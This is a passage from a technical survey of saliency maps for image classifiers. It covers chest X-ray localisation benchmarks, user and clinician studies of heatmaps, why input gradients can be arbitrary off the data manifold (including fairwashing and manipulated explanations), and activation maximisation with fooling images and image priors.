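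Other misleading cues lie in the same part of the image as the proper evidence. Kirchler and colleagues trained a network to recognise smiles, and four kinds of heatmap all concentrated on the mouth and, to some extent, the eyes. But when they altered the faces with a generative model, darker skin pushed the prediction towards "not smiling" and more makeup pushed it towards "smiling", while in some faces closing an open mouth hardly changed the score. This evidence comes from a handful of faces, but it illustrates a general limitation. A heatmap shows where the network is sensitive, but not whether it responds to the shape of the mouth or the colour of the lips.

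### Outlining disease on chest X-rays

Medical researchers often judge a heatmap by whether it covers the disease. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared seven methods this way: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation, and occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding to serve as the correct answers, and three others outlined the same findings as a human benchmark.

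Saporta and colleagues turned each heatmap into an outline by keeping the pixels above a threshold. They measured its overlap with the correct outline by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. If a lesion covers 100 pixels and the heatmap covers those and 200 others, the overlap is 100/300, or 0.33. They also recorded the hit rate, the proportion of X-rays in which the brightest point of the map fell inside the correct outline. They counted only findings that the network had detected, so that missed diagnoses would not lower the maps' scores.

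Grad-CAM generally did best, but worse than the radiologists. In the July 2022 version of the study, its overlap was on average 26.6% lower than theirs and its hit rate 29.4% lower. For lung lesions the overlap was 76.2% lower, but for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 56.1% higher. Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places.

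Given one X-ray with a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, and one without, the network gives the one with the device a higher score 96.9% of the time (a probability called the AUROC). Yet the brightest point of the map fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Grad-CAM may have put the evidence in the wrong place, since its coarse grid can hardly follow a thin tube. Or the network may have relied partly on other signs that the patient was seriously ill, in which case a map that missed the tube could be faithful. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the network or the method is at fault.

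A large overlap is just as ambiguous. Poolpol and colleagues point out that a heatmap may cover a lesion merely because of the structure of the image or the way it was prepared. In their example of a malignant breast scan, every class-specific method highlighted the tumour, although the methods had very different scores on the deletion test. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes it as confirmation bias when we are tempted to trust a map because it marks what we would look at, but still considers such comparisons useful for debugging.

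Overlap is also a poor guide to whether the diagnosis is correct. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested this at three sites with two network architectures and three explanation methods. It measured error detection by AUROC, which here is the probability that a detector rates a wrong prediction as more suspicious than a right one. The results rule out an AUROC gain of more than 0.011 from adding the maps to the network's own confidence when the detector is calibrated before deployment, and of more than 0.024 when it is recalibrated at the new hospital. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM localises better when the network is confident, which may explain why the map adds little to the confidence score. No radiologists read the heatmaps in the 2026 study, and they might use them in ways that a numerical score does not capture.

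### Accepting or rejecting a prediction

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to accept or reject labels that a ResNet-34 had given to photographs. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. One group saw nothing else, and the others also received one kind of explanation:

- a Grad-CAM map;
- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that keeps the class score highest;
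- a map from a salient-object detector, a separate network that finds the most conspicuous object in a photograph and takes no account of the ResNet-34;
- the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph.

The ResNet-34 had classified a third of the photographs correctly and a third wrongly. The remaining third contained small artificial changes that had misled it. The participants' decisions were correct in the following percentages of cases:

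| Shown to the user | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Confidence and extremal perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Confidence and salient object | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Confidence and similar training images | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, seeing similar training images helped people judge the model significantly more than Grad-CAM did. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a heatmap often highlights the main object whether the label is right or wrong. In one case the network mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet. Users could compare the photograph with training images of lorikeets, which had a blue and orange pattern that the bird lacked. Dog breeds are harder because the training images may show a nearly identical breed, which makes a wrong label more convincing.

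Heatmaps look more useful if the artificially altered images are left out and the rest are weighted by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. The network alone, accepting its labels above a fixed level of confidence, was then right about 80.79% of them. People who saw the confidence score reached 84.79%, and those who also saw a heatmap reached up to 88.77%. But people who saw maps from the salient-object detector also did at least six points better than the network alone. A map can thus be useful without explaining the network, perhaps because it directs people's attention to the right object. On ordinary dog photographs, people with heatmaps did worse than the network alone, and only those shown similar training images did better.

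Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet task with 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The six who saw training images were right 76.67% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.00% of the time. The groups are too small to estimate the difference reliably, but researchers who knew how Grad-CAM works evidently still made many mistakes with its maps. Among the lay users, the correlation between a heatmap's localisation score and the accuracy of their decisions never exceeded 0.22.

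In *HIVE* (2021), Kim, Meister and colleagues tested Grad-CAM and three models designed to be interpretable. They ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each, and left out the names of the classes so that people had to rely on the explanations. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed it. With Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. Kim and colleagues attribute this trust to confirmation bias. The studies had no group without explanations, so we don't know how much of the trust came from the maps rather than from a general inclination to agree.

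In another task, participants saw maps for four possible classes and had to pick the correct class. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 71.2% of the time for birds that the network had classified correctly, but only 26.4% of the time for birds it had misclassified, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When asked instead which class the network had predicted, they were right for 53.6% of the misclassified birds. The maps therefore gave participants some information about the network's prediction, but did not help them tell whether it was correct.

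Participants still liked having explanations. They would give them up only for a model whose accuracy was 6.2% higher for low-risk uses and 10.9% higher for high-risk ones. This preference can be harmful, and average accuracy may hide the harm. Suppose a network is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without maps, a user accepts 64 of the 80 right predictions and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, making 74 correct decisions. With maps, the user trusts the network more and accepts 72 right predictions and 16 wrong ones. The number of correct decisions rises to 76, but the user also accepts six more wrong predictions, which may matter more if each one is a missed cancer.

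### Studies with clinicians

Doctors know what a disease looks like, so results from lay people judging birds may not apply to them. More recent studies of clinicians have mostly found benefits of a similar size, though there are some clearer successes. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons in which, as with the lay users, seeing a map added little to seeing the network's prediction. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a SmoothGrad map. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanations, 31% were changed for the worse.

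Favourable opinions of a map are therefore weak evidence that it helps. In a study of 97 clinicians covered by the same review, participants rated Grad-CAM highly for understandability and trust. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), however, seven radiologists looked at five maps of muscle images, and most found the maps of little diagnostic use. Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* gave saliency maps the lowest satisfaction score of the explanations they tried. One objected that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident". Others wanted more attention to the borders between structures, where a surgeon can do the most damage.

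Persuasion is a serious risk in medicine because doctors already defer to wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment didn't include heatmaps, so it doesn't show whether a map would have lowered accuracy further or given the radiologists a reason to reject the wrong suggestions.

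*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which explanations made clinicians better at accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, but it also reports over-reliance when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), radiologists in a 2024 experiment were more accurate with local explanations based on features than with global ones based on typical examples. This comparison doesn't establish that local explanations are better than the prediction alone. An earlier study found that explanations helped less experienced clinicians the most and gave experienced ones no significant benefit.

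The largest improvement comes from a 2026 study of lung cancer, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. Three radiologists assessed 912 images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they needed about a quarter less time. Heatmaps suit this task because a tumour is a local object that a radiologist can overlook but recognise once it is highlighted. But the radiologists had already seen every image once, and a bright spot also reveals the network's prediction. The second look or the prediction may therefore account for some or all of the improvement.

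*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a 2025 study of genetic syndromes, compared clinicians who saw only the network's prediction with others who also saw explanations. For one photograph of a person with Noonan syndrome, which the network had identified correctly, the group with explanations improved more and became more confident. An expert suggested that the saliency map had drawn attention to the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign of the syndrome. The researchers picked this photograph because the two groups differed so much on it, so it is weak evidence about the average benefit. The map may have helped because the clinicians knew what the slant meant and could check it in the photograph.

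## The data manifold: why gradients can point away from realistic inputs

A network is trained only on realistic images. If these images lie near a low-dimensional surface, most directions in input space lead away from it, and the training data don't determine how steeply the output should rise or fall in those directions. The input gradient includes the slopes in all these directions, so much of it may have little to do with how the network treats realistic images. This may be one reason why gradient maps look speckled.

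### Two credit models that agree on every applicant

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate the problem with a bank that scores loan applicants. The inputs are gender (1 for a man, −1 for a woman), income and taxes, in units that make them similar in size. Everyone pays tax at the same rate, so taxes = 0.4 × income. Here are the weights of two linear models:

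| | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 |

For a man with an income of 2 and taxes of 0.8, model A gives 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 and model B gives 0.9 + 800.2 − 800 = 1.1. The models' scores differ by 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes). This is zero for every real applicant, so the models cannot be distinguished by testing them on real applicants.

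The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights. Model A's gradient clearly shows that gender dominates. In model B's gradient, gender looks negligible next to income and taxes, although under both models a woman scores 1.8 less than a man with the same income. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, since it gives 0.9, 800.2 and −800 for the man above. A bank could therefore use model B's explanation to hide discrimination, which is what "fairwashing" in the title means.

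Model B's gradient is nevertheless correct. If a clerk enters taxes of 0.81 instead of 0.8, model B's score falls by 10 and model A's doesn't change. But this difference only matters for combinations of income and taxes that no real applicant has.

### The undetermined-gradient theorem

Anders and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with nonlinear classifiers and curved surfaces. Let D be the number of input values and d the dimension of the data manifold. Take a predictor f with bounded derivatives and any target map h. Then there is another predictor f̃ that agrees with f everywhere on the manifold, and whose gradient there satisfies

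(1/D) Σ_i (∂f̃/∂x_i − h_i)² ≤ d/D

The bound assumes that the gradient of f and the target are rescaled so that no entry exceeds 0.5 in absolute value. To derive it, we use coordinates whose first d axes run along the manifold and whose other D − d axes lead away from it. Because f̃ agrees with f on the manifold, its first d derivatives are fixed. Each can differ from the target by at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so their squared errors add up to at most d. The other derivatives are free and can match the target exactly.

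For the pictures of the sculpted face, d is 3 and D is 4,096, so the bound is about 0.0007. If the target's entries are typically around 0.1, their mean square is about 0.01, which is much larger than the bound, so the gradient of f̃ reproduces the target closely. With d = 10 and D = 1,024, the bound is about 0.01, roughly equal to that mean square, so it guarantees very little.

The theorem shows only that a suitable smooth function exists, and a network of a given design may not be able to represent it. But Anders and colleagues also produced altered networks for handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. The networks' plain gradient and Integrated Gradients maps showed the number 42 whatever was in the image, while accuracy changed by only about 0.2 percent.

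*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) confirms that the more elaborate gradient methods share the problem. It compares models that give the same outputs on all data that can occur, though one has a nonzero derivative with respect to a variable that doesn't affect its output on that data. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and a time-series version of Integrated Gradients all assigned importance to that variable.

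### What ordinary training leaves behind

Nobody has to tamper with a network for its gradient to contain arbitrary parts. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study networks trained on data that lie in a flat subspace. Each training step changes a first-layer neuron's weights by a combination of training inputs. These inputs all lie in the subspace, so the part of the weights perpendicular to it keeps the random values it had before training. If a is the share of neurons that are active, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data very probably has a length of at least

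√(a(D − d)/(2D))

With half the neurons active and 90% of the directions perpendicular to the data, this is about 0.47. The untrained network's whole gradient has length about 0.7, so a substantial part of the initial randomness remains after training.

Smaller initial weights, or a penalty on large weights during training, reduce what is left over. The proof covers only two-layer networks in which just the first layer learns, although Melamed and colleagues' experiments suggest that deeper networks behave similarly. Real images lie fairly close to a flat subspace, though not exactly in one. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, but 216 directions account for 95% of the variance across the dataset.

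High accuracy on new images does not show that the leftover part is small. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) prove in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that, for two-layer ReLU networks, the gap between d and D does not affect performance on new data but makes the network more vulnerable to small changes that move an input off the manifold.

### Adding the same function to every logit

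Logit gradients have a further freedom that doesn't depend on a manifold. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider what happens when one adds the same function r(x) to the logit of every class. The factor exp(r(x)) then cancels in the softmax:

exp(f_c + r) / Σ_j exp(f_j + r) = exp(f_c) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The probabilities stay the same for every input, realistic or not, but each logit's gradient changes by ∂r/∂x. If r is five times the brightness of a corner pixel, that pixel can light up in the map of every class even if no probability depends on it. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on the ImageNet classifier VGG19. After such a change, Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner instead of a football, but maps computed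 from the probabilities did not change.

This does not affect the gradient of a probability, which depends on the logit gradient minus the average logit gradient, Σ_j p_j ∂f_j/∂x. Adding r raises both by ∂r/∂x, so the change cancels. But the part of the probability's gradient that points off the manifold is still undetermined. If models A and B pass their scores through a sigmoid to get a probability of approval, the sigmoid multiplies both gradients by the same factor, which only rescales the difference between them.

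If logit gradients can vary so freely, it is odd that those of ordinary networks resemble objects at all. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier implicitly models what images of each class look like, with exp(f_c(x)) proportional to the probability density of x among images of class c. On this account, the logit gradient points towards more typical images of the class, and it looks structured if the implicit density resembles the real one.

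To test this, they trained networks on the small photographs of CIFAR-100 with an extra loss term that made the implicit density either more or less like the real one. A closer resemblance gave clearer gradient maps, but accuracy fell from 78.01% to 72.20%. They then used each network's gradients to score pixels, and deleted the lowest-scoring pixels from images given to the ordinary network, which was trained without the extra term. That network kept more of its accuracy when the scores came from the network with the better density than from its own gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret count this in favour of the better density. But a map computed without the ordinary network can hardly reveal anything peculiar to it, so the map probably did better because it showed where the objects were. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers.

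### Curvature and small changes to the image

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, kept the network fixed and changed the image, the reverse of the cases so far. For six kinds of map, they found barely visible changes to photographs that left VGG-16's output almost the same but made the map look like that of an unrelated photograph.

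The reason is geometric. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it, just as the steepest way up a hill is perpendicular to the contour line. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way. If n(x) is the gradient scaled to a length of one, then for two nearby inputs x and y on the surface

‖n(x) − n(y)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · dist(x, y)

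where λ_max is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood and dist is the distance along the surface. A curvature of 100 is that of a circle with a radius of 0.01, on which a step of 0.01 turns the gradient by about 57 degrees. In a ReLU network the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, where the curvature is infinite.

Dombrowski and colleagues therefore compute the map with a smooth function in place of each ReLU:

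softplus(a) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βa))

A smaller β rounds the edges more and tightens the bound. Setting β to around 1 largely restored the original maps. SmoothGrad had a similar effect, and for a single neuron the two methods are equivalent if the noise has a particular distribution. Softplus takes one backward pass instead of dozens, but its map describes a smoother network than the one that made the prediction. A map's stability is also weak evidence that it explains the prediction, since the guided backpropagation map of the panda stayed the same even when the network's prediction changed.

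### Projecting onto the tangent space

Anders and colleagues propose a remedy for the undetermined part, which is to remove it. They project the gradient onto the tangent space, so that only the directions along the data manifold remain. In the credit example, the vector n = (0, 0.4, −1) is perpendicular to all the data, and projecting a weight vector w means subtracting its component along n:

w − ((w·n)/(n·n)) n

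For model A, w·n is 0.04 and n·n is 1.16, so the projected gradient is about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034). Model B has exactly the same projected gradient, and gender is its largest entry. The projection assigns 0.034 to taxes even though model A ignores them. Taxes always move with income among real applicants, so their scores alone can't show whether a model uses income or taxes. The projected gradient shows how the score varies among real applicants, but the projection removes the difference between the two formulas.

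For images, one has to estimate the tangent space. For digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR-10 has too few images for that, so they trained an autoencoder and took the directions in which its decoder's output changes most when the code changes. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The projected maps of the original and altered networks looked much alike and were less noisy than ordinary maps. Even altering networks specifically to make the projected maps misleading was much less successful than doing the same with ordinary maps. Anders and colleagues expect the method to need a lot of computation and be difficult to apply to ImageNet.

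Other methods build the manifold into the attribution. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) replaces the straight line from baseline to input with the shortest path along a surface learned by a VAE. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that keeps the straight line but chooses the baseline so that the attributions align with the manifold's tangent space. One can also differentiate through a generator with respect to its latent code instead of the pixels.

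In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) proved a similar theorem for activations inside language models. However, they found that using projection to remove the part of the derivatives that points off the surface made a gradient-based readout of those activations considerably worse, because that part carried useful information.

### How much of an attribution lies in the tangent space

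Bordt and colleagues turned the idea into a measurement. If E is an attribution and P projects onto the tangent space at the image, they compute

‖P E‖ / ‖E‖

which is 1 if the attribution lies entirely in the tangent space and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. For the gradients of the two credit models, the fraction is 0.999 for model A and 0.0008 for model B. Even a random vector has some component in the tangent space, with an expected fraction of about √(d/D), which Bordt and colleagues write as √(k/d).

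They used six datasets: handwritten digits in two sizes, a larger collection of handwritten characters, CIFAR-10, chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, and photographs of retinas. For the small digits, they trained a VAE and used its decoder to generate a new dataset. Every image in it lies on a known 10-dimensional surface in a 1,024-dimensional space, so the random level is about 0.1. For CIFAR-10, they replaced each photograph with an autoencoder's reconstruction.

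The plain gradient's alignment with the tangent space was above the random level on all six datasets, but Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and the product of gradient and input were better aligned every time. The best of these three varied by dataset. On the small digits it was the product, with an average fraction of 0.40, compared with 0.31 for the gradient. These fractions compare lengths, so only about a tenth of the gradient's squared length (0.31²) lies in the tangent space.

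Bordt and colleagues then showed people pairs of maps without telling them what the maps were:

| Question | Comparison | Fraction in tangent space | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which better highlights the object? (CIFAR-10, 300 trials) | Gradient / gradient times input | 0.27 / 0.43 | 36 / 217 |
| Which is more structured? (digits, 600 trials) | Perpendicular part / tangent part | 0 / 1 | 0 / 580 |
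| Which is more structured? (digits, 600 trials) | Less aligned map / more aligned map | 0.32 / 0.38 | 143 / 315 |

People clearly prefer aligned maps, but their answers show which maps look plausible, not which are faithful to the network. On CIFAR-10, they may also have preferred the product because it keeps the photograph's outlines. The autoencoder's code for CIFAR-10 has 144 entries, so a random direction would score about 0.22, and the plain gradient's 0.27 is not much better than chance.

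### Why robust networks have clearer gradients

Adversarial training uses images with small changes chosen to mislead the network, so that it learns to ignore such changes. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, it raised the average fraction of the gradient in the tangent space from 0.31 to 0.68 on the small digits, and it also improved alignment on the other datasets. In ordinary training, the fraction started at the random level, rose quickly and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. A network can generalise well and still have poorly aligned gradients. Bordt and colleagues constructed a problem on which a classifier makes no errors, yet its gradient lies in the tangent space for about half the inputs and is perpendicular to it for the other half.

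Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the effect of robustness. Adding Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation σ to the input changes the output by an average squared amount of about σ²‖∇f‖². Noise restricted to directions off the manifold changes it by about σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient in those directions. The ratio of the second amount to the first is ‖∇f_off‖²/‖∇f‖², the share of the squared gradient that lies outside the tangent space. The gradient is therefore aligned if and only if the network is comparatively insensitive to small changes off the manifold.

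Adversarial training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but a network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart. Training can remove the rest without reducing accuracy. On CIFAR-10, moderate robust training reduced sensitivity off the manifold and left sensitivity along it roughly constant. The gradients also came to resemble those of a diffusion model trained on the same kind of images. With stronger training, sensitivity along the manifold fell as well, and accuracy dropped steeply. Robust training doesn't help explain an existing network, because it produces a different network with its own basis for its predictions.

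### Gradients that mark an irrelevant block

A gradient can also mislead by highlighting a realistic part of the image that doesn't matter. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built the BlockMNIST dataset to test this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* Each image consists of two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern hardly ever changed a prediction, so they relied on the digit. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted the pattern as well as the digit.

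Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient marks places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. To check, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit is always on top, and the gradients then highlighted only the digit. They also prove that leakage occurs in a simplified case where each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and the rest are zero. A very wide two-layer network can separate the classes with the largest possible margin and still have equally large derivatives for all five positions, whichever one is nonzero.

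The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ behaves this way. Its gradient correctly gives the sensitivity to each position, which again differs from that position's contribution. Multiplying the gradient by the input would leave only the signal here, but not in BlockMNIST, because the pattern has bright pixels of its own.

Shah and colleagues also ran a variant of ROAR on four image datasets. They retrained networks on only the pixels with the largest gradients, or only those with the smallest, and compared the accuracies. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative when less than 40% of pixels were kept. With adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients were more informative. These retraining results have the usual weakness that they concern new networks. A result on BlockMNIST doesn't depend on retraining: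 the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

### Structured maps and faithful maps

BlockMNIST also shows why alignment with the data manifold is not enough. In a photograph of a dog beside a book, moving the book slightly gives another realistic photograph, so a map that highlights the book may lie well within the tangent space even if the network ignores books. Srinivas and colleagues therefore distinguish the data manifold from a "signal manifold", which contains only the variation that matters for the class. They prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier lies on the signal manifold. When an irrelevant letter A was added to pictures of digits, an ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in a robust network. But the network being explained is not an ideal classifier, and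 if it has learned to use the book, a faithful map should highlight it.

Bordt and colleagues treat alignment as necessary but not sufficient. They point out that one could display a random vector from the tangent space as a map. It would look structured, because every change within the tangent space does, but it would have no connection to the network and would fail the randomisation tests.

In one experiment, they ranked the pixels of the small digits by how much of each pixel's direction lies in the tangent space, without using the classifier. This ranking did better in the ROAR test than the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and the product of gradient and input. On this dataset, a map can evidently score well in ROAR by highlighting where digits vary, so a good score is not evidence that the map reflects what the classifier does.

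One can also dispute whether alignment is necessary. Bordt and colleagues hold that an attribution with no meaningful relation to the data is not an explanation, even if the network is highly sensitive to what it marks. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know why an ordinary photograph got its label. But an engineer who wants to know how a network will react to a faulty sensor or a deliberate attack needs the directions that the projection removes. Similarly, the clerk's typing error matters for model B but not for model A.

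## Activation maximisation: synthesising the input a unit prefers

Activation maximisation uses the input gradient to build an image rather than to explain an existing one. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixel values by gradient ascent to increase a unit's activation.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, using networks that had learned from handwritten digits and small patches of photographs. Among all images with a given norm, they looked for the one with the highest activation a(x):

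x* = arg max a(x), where ‖x‖ = ρ

The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Without a limit on it, increasing the contrast alone could often raise the activation indefinitely. Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels, rescaled the image to the dataset's average norm after every step along the gradient, and stopped when the activation hardly rose any more.

Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to the logits of their ImageNet classifier and replaced the fixed norm with a penalty. They maximised a(x) − c‖x‖², where a(x) is now the logit and c sets the strength of the penalty. With a step size η, the update rule is

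x ← x + η (∂a/∂x − 2cx)

They maximised the logit to leave out the competing classes, and found that images made by maximising probabilities were less clear. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found the same in *Feature Visualization*, but suggest that the softmax may simply be harder to optimise. However, an image that maximises a logit may not show what is unique to the class. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that an image maximising the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the unit for "impala", a similar antelope.

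### The linear case

For a linear unit, a(x) = w·x, one can find the answer without a search. The gradient of w·x − c‖x‖² is w − 2cx, which is zero at

x = w/(2c)

The preferred input therefore has the same pattern as the weights. If w = (3, −1) and c = 0.5, the result is (3, −1). Doubling c halves the contrast but leaves the pattern unchanged. The fixed norm gives ρw/‖w‖, which also has the same pattern. For a filter in the first layer, activation maximisation therefore shows nothing that we couldn't see by displaying the filter.

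In a deep network, the gradient changes with the image, but if the search converges to a smooth point, ∂a/∂x equals 2cx there. The resulting image is therefore a rescaled copy of the gradient at that point, and anything arbitrary in the gradient also appears in the image.

The two credit models, which agree on every real applicant, illustrate the problem. With c = 0.5, each model's preferred applicant is its list of weights, so model B's has an income of 400.1 and taxes of −1000. If we search only among applicants who pay tax at the usual rate, we get the same applicant for both models, given by their shared projected gradient. An image prior is meant to restrict the search over pictures in a similar way, although nobody knows the exact rule that pictures follow.

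### Why not look at real images?

The obvious alternative to activation maximisation is to run many photographs through the network and display those that activate the unit most. Photographs are already realistic, and one can also look at those that activate the unit only moderately, whereas activation maximisation usually gives a single extreme example.

However, photographs don't show which of their contents a unit responds to. If a unit responds strongly to a bird on a branch, it may be detecting the bird or the branch. Cadena (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, notes that it can be hard to identify what the top image patches have in common. Optimisation builds the image from the unit's own gradient, so it can separate what causes the activation from what merely appears alongside the cause in photographs, as Olah and colleagues argue.

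The top photographs may also be too similar to show everything a unit responds to. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a channel that also responded to the faces of a cat and a lion, although the nine training patches that activated it most all showed human faces. Another channel's top nine patches showed dogs, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket, and the synthesised images partly revealed this.

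### Unrecognisable images and near-certain labels

Without a prior, the search usually produces noise. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed that a classifier can label such images confidently. They tested LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, and AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, on images produced in three ways.

The first was an evolutionary algorithm that altered individual pixels at random and kept the changes that raised the network's confidence. In fewer than 50 generations, it produced static-like images that LeNet classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, the median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image that reached 99%.

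The second method evolved formulas that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetric and repeating patterns. After 5,000 generations, the median confidence on ImageNet was 88.11%, similar to that for real photographs. The third method, gradient ascent on the class probability, reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable images.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest this happens because a classifier only has to separate the classes. The region of input space it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the region that photographs of starfish occupy. An image deep inside the larger region can get a confident label even if it is far from any photograph of a starfish.

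Such images are easy to find because the input has so many dimensions. Suppose an input has 150,528 values and the derivative of a logit with respect to each one has a size of 0.01. Changing every value by 0.01 in the right direction then raises the logit by about 15, if the derivatives stay the same. These small, inconspicuous changes need not form a recognisable pattern. Olah and colleagues suggest that the noise is so fine-grained partly because pooling layers, and convolutions that skip positions, leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

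Some of the images are meaningful, though. The evolved starfish image combined the blue of water with the orange of a starfish, and the baseball image had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. AlexNet apparently added up local evidence without much regard for the arrangement of the whole object. A method that always returned one well-formed baseball would hide this behaviour.

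Nguyen and colleagues also tried to make the networks harder to fool by retraining them with an extra class for the fooling images. LeNet was as easy to fool after 15 rounds of retraining as before. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence for newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network had learned to detect the style of the evolved images. It also assigned the fooling-image class to 45 of 70 evolved pictures that people can recognise.

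### Hand-made priors

A hand-made prior pushes the image towards some simple property of photographs. It can be a penalty, as in Simonyan and colleagues' objective, or a small correction r after each step, as Yosinski and colleagues prefer:

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

For the norm penalty, r multiplies every pixel by a number slightly below 1. These are the most common priors:

| Prior | How it works | What it suppresses | Drawback |
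|---|---|---|---|
| Norm penalty | Shrinks all pixel values | A few extreme pixels that dominate the image | Does not distinguish noise from smooth shapes |
| Gaussian blur | Averages each pixel with its neighbours | Fine noise | Softens real edges |
| Total variation | Penalises differences between neighbouring pixels | Fine noise | Discourages real edges |
| Jitter, rotation and scaling | Moves the image slightly before each step | Patterns that work only in one exact position | Deeper networks need more and larger movements |
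| Fourier parameterisation | Takes larger steps for coarse patterns than for fine ones | Rapid growth of fine noise | Noise can still accumulate |

The rows of pixels (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1) have the same norm, so a norm penalty is the same for both. Their total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbours, is 3 for the first and 1 for the second. Jitter shifts the input during the search. A unit with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) has an activation of 4 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1), but −4 if the stripes move by one pixel. The average over the two positions is 0, so adding these stripes doesn't raise the average activation in a search with jitter.

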